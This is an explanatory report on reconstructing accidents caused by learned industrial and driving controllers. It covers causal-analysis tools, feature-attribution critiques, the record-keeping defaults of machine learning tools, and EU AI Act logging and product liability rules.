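*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that analyses recordings of the messages passed between the parts of a driving system, without needing to run the driving software again. The tool first discards the parts of the recording unrelated to the crash, then compares the software's predictions about other vehicles with what those vehicles did later in the recording.

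ACAV checks possible causes in a fixed order. If the software decided to ignore the other vehicle, ACAV identifies that decision as the cause. If the software considered the vehicle but predicted the wrong path, ACAV identifies the prediction as the cause. If the prediction was right, ACAV checks whether the software made a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction, and then whether the planned speed was unsafe. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, ACAV reports that the car was out of control, perhaps because it skidded.

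In one simulated crash, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had mispredicted another vehicle's path. By the time it predicted the path correctly, the car was travelling at 39 km/h and less than 14 metres away. It decided to give way but couldn't stop in time.

Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 110 simulated crashes of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. ACAV found at least one cause for 103 of them. But "out of control" was among the causes in all 103, because every crash took place in simulated rain or snow, so investigators would learn little from it about any particular crash.

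A second test used 1,206 crashes in versions of Apollo where the researchers had planted faults. ACAV correctly identified the causes of 96% of crashes from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults. This is stronger evidence because the researchers knew the right answers in advance.

ACAV depends on logs of intermediate values. When the researchers applied it to Autoware, another driving system, the messages did not include the priority the software gave each nearby vehicle, so ACAV could no longer detect mistakes in priority.

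In a plant, this kind of comparison would work only for a controller that makes forecasts. Google's cooling system makes them, but the pump's controller does not.

#### Changing one thing at a time

The ROCAS tool instead reruns the crash in a simulator with small changes. It needs the recorded positions of the car and everything around it, a map, and a working copy of the driving software. Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a car that stops suddenly on a roundabout.

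ROCAS first finds the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, in this case removing a red truck. It then compares the messages inside the software in the runs with and without the truck to find the part that first behaved differently. Finally, it puts the truck back and changes that part's settings, again as little as possible.

A neural network in the car estimated the probability that it should brake, and the car braked whenever the estimate exceeded 0.1. The red truck partly resembled a red traffic light, which raised the estimate to about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through, while changing the car's maximum speed made no difference. ROCAS therefore reported the threshold as the cause.

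This is a but-for test, much simpler than Halpern's definition of actual causation. ROCAS looks for causes only among the settings, although the high estimate was as much a cause as the low threshold. Engineers who raised the threshold would prevent this accident without learning why the network confused a truck with a traffic light. They might also make the car slower to brake for a real traffic light. Feng and colleagues did test the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenarios, and the cars completed more of their journeys than before.

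Comparing messages saves a lot of time because Apollo has 1,114 settings. Without this step, the search found no responsible setting within 12 hours. The tests covered 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, and the full method found a responsible setting for 10 of those types. The other two had no responsible setting because the software lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side.

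ROCAS is much less useful for an end-to-end system, in which one learned model turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. It can still identify the truck, but the system has no separate parts to compare. Many learned plant controllers are closer to this design than to Apollo's.

### Real incidents without replay

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, describe a method that needs no simulator. They developed it for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation starts with a short staff report and a recording from the truck, often several gigabytes. The method also needs the truck's source code.

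Conventional software first searches the recording for unusual signals and messages, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several language-model agents then look for the cause independently, each with a different method. For example, one builds a fault tree like those from the Texas City investigation, and another traces messages through the code. A final step ranks their explanations, giving more weight to those that several agents reached separately.

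If the report includes a guess about the cause, only one agent receives it, because in early experiments a single agent tended to adopt whatever explanation the report suggested. In one case, a truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a dangerous drop and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The truck had briefly exceeded its limit, which switched off the software's search for dangerous terrain. The person who reported the case had noticed the extra speed and blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the full report followed this wrong theory. One of the separate agents, which knew about the extra speed but not the theory, found the real fault.

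The researchers tested the method on 12 past incidents whose eventual repair they knew. The files named in its top three explanations included the correct one in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same tools. The method typically cost $8.69 per incident, against $0.94 for the single agent, but even the higher figure is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the correct repair judged the explanations independently. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other did so in only four. In three cases, the method found the right part of the code but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

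The known cause in every case was a fault in the code, so the tests did not include a failure that came from a model's learned parameters. Seegers and colleagues also warn that the timeline may omit a cause that looks normal, such as a missing message or a value within its usual range. The method could therefore miss a failure like the pump's, where the controller's false level of 40% was ordinary except that it never changed.

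| Method | What investigators need | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAYDAY | Extra logs from inside the control program | 10 drone crashes | Traced to faults in the code |
| ACAV | Messages between parts of the software | 110 simulated crashes; 1,206 with planted faults | Cause found in 103; 96% correct for prediction faults and 86% for planning faults |
| ROCAS | Recorded positions and messages, working software, simulator | 144 simulated accidents of 12 types | Responsible setting found for 10 types |
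| Volvo trucks | Staff report, recording, source code | 12 past incidents | Right file in 10; engineers accepted an explanation in 9 and 4 |

### Scoring the inputs

None of these methods explains why a neural network produced a particular number. Researchers often investigate this with feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to one output. For images, they usually display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have mattered most.

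The pump controller is simple enough that an investigator can calculate such scores by hand. At 03:30:00 it proposed a speed of 78%, based on the level, the previous speed and the average inflow (0.5 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.5 × 60).

One possible score is the gradient, which is how much the output changes when an input rises slightly. The gradients are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for the proposed speed, but all three are zero for the final command, because the limiter had cut the speed from 78% to 75% and a small change in any input would have made no difference. The level would have had to be below 34% to affect the command.

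Other methods compare each input with a baseline, a reference value that stands for the input's absence. Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch the inputs one by one from their baselines to their actual values and average the effect of each over every possible order. In a simple sum the order doesn't matter, so each score is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal:

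| Baseline for level, previous speed and inflow | Level | Previous speed | Inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Typical values of 50, 65 and 60 | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| True values of 10, 70 and 60 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The level appears to be the least important input when the baseline is zero, and appears to have slowed the pump down when the baseline uses typical values. Only the last row identifies the false reading, and investigators can choose that baseline only if they already know the true level was 10%. Its score of 15 repeats the result of the single-step what-if replay, in which the proposed speed fell from 78% to 63%.

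#### Tests of the scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a network's learned parameters with random numbers. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it. Maps from some methods, including simple gradients, did change. Maps from other methods, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same even when the network could no longer recognise anything. These maps mostly highlighted the edges of objects, which a program can find without any learning. An investigator might find such a map convincing because it outlined the right object.

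In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested saliency maps on agents that had learned to play video games. Such agents are closer to controllers. One of the games was Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Opening a tunnel through the wall is a good strategy because the ball can then destroy bricks from behind. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. When they moved the tunnel to other parts of the wall, the highlighting did not reliably follow. The highlighting seemed to depend heavily on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent understood tunnels.

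Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, scores from popular methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. The proof applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model.

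For example, suppose two controllers each set a valve from a single level reading. Controller A opens the valve to the same percentage as the level. Controller B opens it steadily from 0% to 50% as the level rises from 0% to 30%, then closes it steadily, passing 40% open when the level reaches 40%. At that level, both valves are 40% open. With a baseline of zero, any method whose scores sum to the change in valve opening from the baseline must give the level a score of 40 for both controllers. But if the level rises a little further, controller A opens its valve further and controller B continues to close its valve.

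Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then running the model repeatedly with different inputs. For an investigator, this means replaying the incident with changed inputs to see what the controller would have done.

#### The case for using scores

Defenders of these methods dispute some of the tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that randomising a network from its output end leaves its early layers intact at first. Strong signals from those layers probably still have a large effect on the output, so a correct saliency map should not change completely. They also show that meaningless maps can do well on such tests.

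The impossibility results also describe only what can happen, without showing how often it does. Controller B is an odd design, and engineers might notice its behaviour in ordinary testing. If a network's output changes smoothly and fairly steadily between the baseline and the actual inputs, the scores may be a good guide.

The most practical argument for scores is that they help investigators decide what to test first. An investigator can easily run a single-step replay for each of 300 inputs, but those inputs form 44,850 pairs, and replaying the whole 40 minutes before the accident for every pair could take a long time. Starting with the highest-scoring inputs seems reasonable, as long as investigators base their conclusions on the replays. Atrey and colleagues similarly recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations rather than to prove them.

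Even a correct score describes only how the network used its inputs, not whether those inputs were accurate or how the plant responded. In the pump accident, the network responded normally to a reported level of 40%. An investigator who examined only the network could have explained its output perfectly without discovering that the transmitter had failed.

### From staged accidents to real ones

Researchers can measure how often a method is right on staged accidents, because they know the cause in advance. Investigators of a real accident can rarely be so certain of the cause. The two engineers who judged the truck incidents could see the correct repair and still disagreed in five of the 12 cases.

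The choice of test accidents can make a method look better than it is. ACAV distinguishes five kinds of cause, and the researchers planted faults in the prediction and planning software, both of which it checks. A real accident might have a cause not on its list, such as a damaged network cable that delays messages. ACAV could then wrongly identify the prediction that used the late messages as the cause, and investigators could not foresee this error from its success rate.

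Simulated accidents also provide unusually good evidence. The recording is complete, the clocks are synchronised, and researchers can rerun the accident in the same simulator that produced it. A simulator of a real plant only approximates the plant. Feng and colleagues used simulations partly because companies treat data from real accidents as confidential and because real experiments are expensive. They also analysed only the last 30 seconds before each accident. Investigators who did the same for the pump accident would begin more than 39 minutes after the transmitter failed.

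Real incidents avoid some of these problems, but researchers have few incidents to study. Finding the right file in 10 of the 12 truck incidents would be consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to 95% if the incidents were a random sample. The researchers selected them for variety, though, so even that range may be misleading.

Plants could also use staged accidents to test their own records. Engineers could run a copy of the controller on a simulator and introduce a fault, such as a frozen transmitter or an old model version. A separate team would then try to find the fault using only the logs that the plant normally keeps. If the team failed, the plant would know, before any real accident, that its logs or methods needed work. Success would not guarantee that the team could explain a real accident.

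## What deployment tools and operators keep in practice

Investigators of a real accident usually have to work with whatever the plant's ordinary software saved. Developers built most machine learning tools to help teams compare models and run online services, so the tools' defaults suit those jobs. Suppose a water utility trains the pump's network itself and installs it on a small computer in the pump's control cabinet. The model may pass through half a dozen tools before it is installed, each keeping a different part of its provenance.

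### Training runs

An experiment tracker stores the settings and results of each training run. In MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, an engineer turns on automatic logging by adding one line before the training code. MLflow then saves measures such as the training loss, settings such as the learning rate, and usually the trained model. It also logs software versions, the name of the file that started the run, and a Git commit hash, which identifies a saved version of the code. The hash does not cover edits the engineer had not yet committed.

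Some platforms turn on logging automatically. Microsoft Fabric, a cloud data service, does this when an engineer opens a notebook. On the "serverless" computers of Databricks, a competing platform, the engineer has to add a line of code to turn it on. Databricks's default settings also disable logging for library versions that the tracker does not support, so a routine upgrade could stop the records without anyone deciding to. The defaults save the model but no examples of its inputs.

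MLflow's automatic logging also varies with the software library. For PyTorch, one of the main libraries for neural networks, it works only if the engineer trains the model with PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that runs the training loop. People who use reinforcement learning often write their own loop, so they would have to log everything by hand. Even with Lightning, MLflow omits some settings left at their default values. If the training uses several optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the model's parameters), MLflow logs the settings of only the first.

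That last gap could easily affect a controller. In actor-critic methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, one network chooses actions and another scores them, and each typically has its own optimizer. The log might then contain the learning rate of only one network.

### Training data

Investigators need the training data to find out whether the controller was trained on conditions like those of the accident. For each dataset, MLflow can record a name, a hash, the source, the column types and summary statistics. In its own example, a table of white wines, the record consists of the hash 2a1e42c4, a count of 4,898 rows, a list of columns and a web address. Investigators can use the hash to check whether a file they have found is the right one, but they cannot use it to rebuild a lost file.

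The recorded source may not help much either. Databricks' *Log Inputs* warns that the source may not exactly reproduce a dataset transformed before logging. If the engineer names no source, MLflow records the location of the code instead. For the pump, the source might be a query to the plant's historian, which will return different data if the plant has since thinned out its old readings.

An investigator can't always rely on a matching hash to show that a dataset is unchanged. When an engineer logs a large or confidential dataset by description only, MLflow computes the hash from the name, source and column types, so someone could replace every number in the file without changing the hash. For large evaluation datasets, MLflow hashes only a sample of the rows, so a change elsewhere in the table could go unnoticed.

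Data versioning tools fill part of this gap by keeping the data. DVC, a popular open-source one, puts a small text file containing a hash into the code repository and stores the data elsewhere. Uploading the data to shared storage takes another command. If an engineer commits the text file, forgets the upload and later replaces the laptop, the repository will contain a reference to data that no longer exists. DVC also has a clean-up command that deletes versions the team no longer uses, which could include the version used to train a controller still in service.

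A controller trained in a simulator, like the one at Yokkaichi, may have no fixed dataset to save. Engineers instead have to deliberately archive the simulator's code, settings and random seeds.

### Registry and container image

A model registry is a catalogue of finished models. MLflow's registry numbers the versions under each name and links each version to the run that produced it. This makes a model fully reproducible only if the engineers also logged the data, code and settings completely, though MLflow's documentation describes it as "enabling full reproducibility".

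Registries also let engineers give a model version an alias, such as "champion", which the production software uses to load the model. Engineers can then replace the model in service by pointing the alias at another version. Suppose "champion" refers to version 6 on the night the pump runs dry, and an engineer moves it to version 7 the next morning. An investigator who loads "champion" that afternoon will test the wrong model. The plant therefore needs a dated log of every reassignment.

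Even that log would not prove which version the controller was running, because many programs load a model once, when they start. If the engineer had moved the alias two days before the accident but nobody had restarted the controller, it would still have been running version 6. Only the controller can log the hash of the file it loaded.

Engineers often install the model in a container image, a package that holds a program with its libraries and settings. The image preserves much of the execution environment, but not the host computer's processor, operating system core or graphics driver. A label such as "pump-controller:latest" may refer to a different image each week, whereas an image's digest, a hash of its contents, always refers to the same one. Many companies automatically delete old images to save space.

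Containers can also lose controller state. Deleting a container erases whatever a program wrote inside it, unless engineers connected the container to outside storage. Management software may replace a crashed container within seconds. The replacement starts with a clean memory, and evidence of the crash may be lost with the old container.

### Records from the controller in service

A feature store may run alongside the controller, computing inputs such as the pump's average inflow and supplying them to the model. It typically has a fast database that holds only the latest value of each input and a slower one that holds the history. The history can include readings that arrived late, so investigators who look up the average inflow at 03:30 may get a figure that the controller never received, much like the interpolated level in the historian.

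A serving log records the inputs a model received and the outputs it returned. This is the closest thing to input retention in ordinary machine learning practice, but engineers usually have to switch it on, and they can often choose to keep only a sample. A 10% sample is enough to check the quality of an online service, but it would capture only about 240 of the 2,400 decisions made during the 40 minutes of the pump accident. To recompute one of those decisions, investigators also need the previous speed, and a random 10% sample has a 1% chance of including both a given decision and the one before it.

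Log files often also have a size limit, and once they reach it, new entries replace the oldest. The pump's full record takes 106 MB a day, so a 50 MB limit would hold about 11 hours. If the controller kept running after the accident at 03:40, new entries would overwrite the record of the accident by about 15:00.

A drift monitor compares recent inputs with the training data to warn engineers that conditions have changed. It generally needs only summaries of the data. For example, the sample monitoring code in MLflow's documentation logs each column's average, spread and percentage of missing values. In the pump accident, the false reading would have raised the day's average level by only about half a percentage point. The percentage of missing values would have been zero if the monitor ran after the preparation code had filled the gap.

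| Tool | What it usually keeps | Optional, sampled or temporary | Inputs in service | Controller state | Execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | Settings, results, trained model | Needs switching on; coverage varies by library | No | No | Software versions used in training |
| Data versioning | Training data and its hash | Upload is a separate step; clean-up can delete versions | No | No | No |
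| Model registry | Numbered versions, link to training run | Registration is optional; aliases move | No | No | List of required software, for many models |
| Container image | Program, libraries, settings | Labels move; old images may expire | No | No | Yes, except hardware, drivers and operating-system core |
| Feature store | Latest prepared inputs, and a history | History may include late readings | Partly | Running averages at most | No |
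| Serving log | Inputs and outputs | Often off or sampled; old entries expire | Yes, if on | Rarely | No |
| Drift monitor | Summary statistics | Raw values often discarded | No | No | No |

A team could use all seven tools in the table at their usual settings and still be unable to replay the pump's decision at 03:30:00. The tools are weakest at saving controller state. Many online services treat each request separately and have no state to save, so developers who build tools for them have little reason to include this feature.

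### Where the chain breaks

Records can also be complete at both ends and have no link between them.

The computer in the control cabinet may be too small for the original network, so an engineer converts version 7 to 8-bit numbers and copies the result over from a laptop. The converted file's hash matches nothing in the registry, so investigators who find the file can't tell which version it came from, and converting version 7 again might not produce an identical file. The engineer could easily prevent this by registering the converted file as its own version and adding the original's hash as a tag, a label that MLflow allows on any version.

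Another break occurs when someone rewrites the code that prepares the model's inputs. Data scientists usually prepare training data in Python, while the plant's engineers may have to write the same steps again in a PLC language. The two versions can easily handle missing readings differently. The Python code works on old data, so it can fill a gap by drawing a line between the readings on either side. The PLC runs live and doesn't yet have the next reading, so it repeats the last one. At 03:30 the Python code would give the pump's network a level of 10%, but the PLC gave it 40%. Investigators who replay the archived model with the archived Python code would get the wrong answer, and nothing in the registry would show the difference. The code that ran that night is in the PLC's program backup, if the plant has one.

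A supplier with remote access can replace the model without involving anyone at the plant. The supplier's registry may contain a complete record of the update, but the plant's change-control file would have no entry for it, and the product's version number on the operator's screen may stay the same. If the supplier reverses a bad update within hours, the model that caused the accident may no longer be on site when investigators arrive. A small program that hashes the model file every time the controller loads it would detect both the update and the reversal, if the supplier lets the plant read the file and the program sends the hashes to a separate computer.

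#### Retired models

A language model that a plant rents over the internet may no longer be available when investigators need it. Suppliers regularly retire old models to free up computers for new ones. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, once one of its main models for developers. After a model is retired, customers can send the same prompt only to a successor, whose answer is not evidence of what the old model would have done. A version that the customer had trained further usually disappears along with the model it was based on.

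A supplier can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later replay possible in principle, but the supplier would have to agree to run the model again with its old software. Investigations can take a year or more, so a plant should ask for a contract that includes notice of retirement and access to the retired model for investigations.

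### What practitioners report

The defaults show what a tool saves if nobody changes them, but not how many teams do. Surveys could measure that, but the available ones mostly measure other things.

In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems*, Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues (2023) asked machine learning staff at the travel company Booking.com which three practices they found most useful in their daily work. From 25 responses they drew up a list of 41 practices. Then 13 practitioners scored how much each practice contributes to various qualities of a system, from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (fully addresses the quality), and the researchers took the median.

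| Practice | Quality | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data versioning | Traceability | 3 |
| Data versioning | Ease of deployment | 0 |
| Logging of metadata and files | Ease of debugging | 3 |
| Documentation | Repeatability | 2 |
| Documentation | Ease of understanding | 4 |

These are opinions about value from experienced staff at one company, Booking.com, and they predate current versions of the tools. They don't show how often anyone there versioned data. The first two rows suggest why a team with a deadline might skip it, since experienced practitioners thought it helped a lot with tracing a model but not at all with deploying one. Chouliaras and colleagues also describe an earlier survey that covered several companies, but it too measured how important practitioners thought each practice was for qualities such as traceability.

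No published survey seems to have established how many industrial plants can recompute a decision made by a learned controller. Researchers could measure this fairly simply by picking one random decision from the previous month at each of 50 plants, asking staff to reproduce it from their records, and counting the successes. Each failure would also identify a missing record. Asking managers whether they "version their models" would be much less informative, since a manager whose team uses a model registry could truthfully say yes even if the plant's controller runs an unregistered file.

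### What is known about utilities

The most direct statement about utilities is in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026), which quotes the view that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. The article's summary attributes this view only to "one expert" and cites no survey or count of utilities, so "most" is an opinion rather than a measurement.

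The remark is still plausible. A utility that kept the usual default settings would have saved few of a model's inputs and almost none of its state. But the article's main examples are forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, and a system that "reads" things may well be a language model processing documents. The remark is therefore weaker evidence about controllers that move valves or set voltages, which may also have PLC logs and fault recorders nearby.

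EPRI reached a milder conclusion from its research on data in utilities' OT security programmes. It found gaps in knowledge that can make it harder to manage data for advanced analytics, and it considers data lineage, the record of where data came from and what changed it, an important prerequisite for trustworthy AI. EPRI thinks existing practices have served utilities well but will not be enough for AI. This too is expert judgement, and EPRI gives no figure for how many utilities keep lineage records.

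New York may soon have something closer to a count of its utilities' AI uses. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of these uses within 60 days, so the first filings were due by 16 November. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that they must also state what type of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and report twice a year.

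The order's broad definition of an AI system includes machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so a New York water utility would have to list the pump's controller. The uses mentioned so far are less directly involved in running equipment. They include predicting outages, analysing drone pictures of vegetation near power lines, and helping large customers connect to the grid sooner. Utility Dive reports that Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. National Grid told The News International that it would provide the inventory.

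The commission's concerns include misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", any of which could lead to an accident that investigators have to reconstruct. But an inventory can list a controller and its type without showing whether anyone saved its inputs. The policies might show more if they specify what staff must log and for how long. Even then, the commission would have to ask for a sample decision to find out whether staff follow them. Reports every six months will also leave out most version changes. A utility that retrains its pump controller monthly could use six models between filings and correctly describe them all as classical machine learning.

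## Laws, guidance and proposed recorders for AI decisions

New York's order requires utilities to list their AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, but this requirement will not apply to infrastructure until December 2027, and the Act does not specify which values a controller must log. A new EU liability law may give suppliers a stronger reason to keep detailed records, because those without them could find it hard to defend themselves in court.

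### Which controllers the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, although the Act can cover AI in some of their equipment through product safety law.

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The amendments exclude systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider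 decides whether a system is intended to have a safety function. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

Suppose a supplier sells the pump's controller as a way to save energy. The exclusion would apply unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Ruined seals alone wouldn't do that, but if the pump is a town's only source of water, a failure could cut off a hospital's supply. Whether the same software is high-risk could therefore depend on whether the town has other pumps.

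The amendments also removed AI in machinery from most of the Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those on keeping logs and reporting incidents, to the EU's machinery rules.

### What the logs must contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logged events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its everyday operation.

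Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. It has no such list for a pump controller, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A controller that logged only its alarms, restarts and version changes might comply, but investigators could not replay its decisions from that log.

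Technical standards should supply some of the detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems and, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is designed for use with a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026, while a related European standard, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage of consultation.

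The European draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a different user. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft also requires risk management to identify which events to log. A log's contents will therefore depend on what the provider thought could go wrong. If nobody had considered that a transmitter might fail, the pump's log might not show that the 40% level was substituted for a missing reading.

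### Keeping logs and reporting incidents

Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Each must keep only the logs it controls, so a plant whose controller runs on a supplier's servers may have no logs to keep and would need a contract that gives it access to the supplier's.

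Six months is about nine times the 20 days that North American solar and wind plants must keep their recordings, but only a quarter of the two years the Texas City investigation took.

The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents. They must do so as soon as they establish that the AI system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than these deadlines:

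| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition these categories come from. A blackout that ends after a few hours may not count as irreversible, but a transformer destroyed during it could count as serious harm to property. Providers can submit an incomplete report first, which makes the two-day deadline easier to meet.

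The AI Act's reporting rules have a large exception for infrastructure. They require a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it. A report on a ruined transformer would then go to a different authority, which might have less experience with AI.

Article 73 also gives evidence some protection. A provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later assessment of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The rule covers only the provider's investigation, so it would not stop a night operator from restarting the pump's controller to restore the water supply. That restart would erase the previous speed and the average inflow from the controller's memory.

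The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### When the duties begin

The amendments delayed the logging rules for critical infrastructure by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026, as National Law Review reports. The main dates are now:

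| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Incident reporting began to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and retention rules begin for infrastructure systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules begin for AI covered by product safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* lists incident reporting as already in force. But the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until later, so the duty probably has little practical effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

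Older controllers may remain exempt for much longer. If a controller is already in service on 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design, unless it is intended for a public authority. The amendments do not specify whether retraining counts as such a change. A company could argue that a network with the same layers, inputs and purpose has the same design, even if every parameter is different.

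### The new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must generally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Proving the defect and its role in the damage would be difficult with a learned controller, because the manufacturer may have most of the evidence.

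The directive therefore requires a manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. They can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would have been useful in the dispute over Tesla's crash files.

In some situations the court will presume part of the claimant's case:

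| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
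| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

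Suppose a learned controller overfills a reservoir and floods a house, and the controller's manufacturer kept only the final commands. The manufacturer can disclose everything it has, so the court might not treat the missing inputs as undisclosed evidence. But the homeowner could argue that nobody can find the cause from the commands alone, and ask the court to apply the presumption based on complexity. The manufacturer would then have to disprove a defect without the records it needs. A full log might have shown that the utility had entered the wrong water-level limit.

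The incentive is weaker for a manufacturer that expects its logs to reveal defects. It may prefer not to create them, and the directive does not require it to. The AI Act's logging duty could help, because a claimant might argue that a missing log breaks a mandatory safety rule. A court would then have to decide whether the logging rule is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, such as a flood.

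Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could lose evidence it needs for its defence. It also remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, so it has a reason to keep old model versions.

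However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the water utility could not use it to claim for the ruined pump. A plant operator that wants its supplier to keep records for that kind of accident needs to require them in the contract.

### Advice for plant operators

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is more specific about industrial plants. It recommends that operators make an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and be able to trace its decisions for compliance and "forensic analysis".

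The guidance also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. This takes little effort and could prevent a serious misunderstanding. In the pump accident, an operator slowed the pump to 50% shortly before 03:30. If the operator and the controller had both sent commands through one shared account, the log would have shown the change but not which of them made it.

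An example in the guidance describes an audit trail for a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The example lists time stamps, inputs and outputs but does not mention controller state or the exact model version. A plant that followed it for the pump would still have to reconstruct the previous speed and average inflow to replay most decisions.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no sampling rates or retention periods, so a plant that logged one set of values a minute and deleted them after a week could reasonably claim to follow it. NERC's recording rules for solar and wind plants specify both, which makes compliance much easier to check. CISA and its partners acknowledge that existing international AI standards were mostly designed for office and business computing, which may be one reason the guidance contains so few numbers.

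### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators do not have to rely on whatever other records survive a crash. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Their recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the machine's internal status. They argued that it would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident.

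In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published, for discussion, a first draft of an open standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes. The draft describes a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. They intended it for investigating accidents and near misses.

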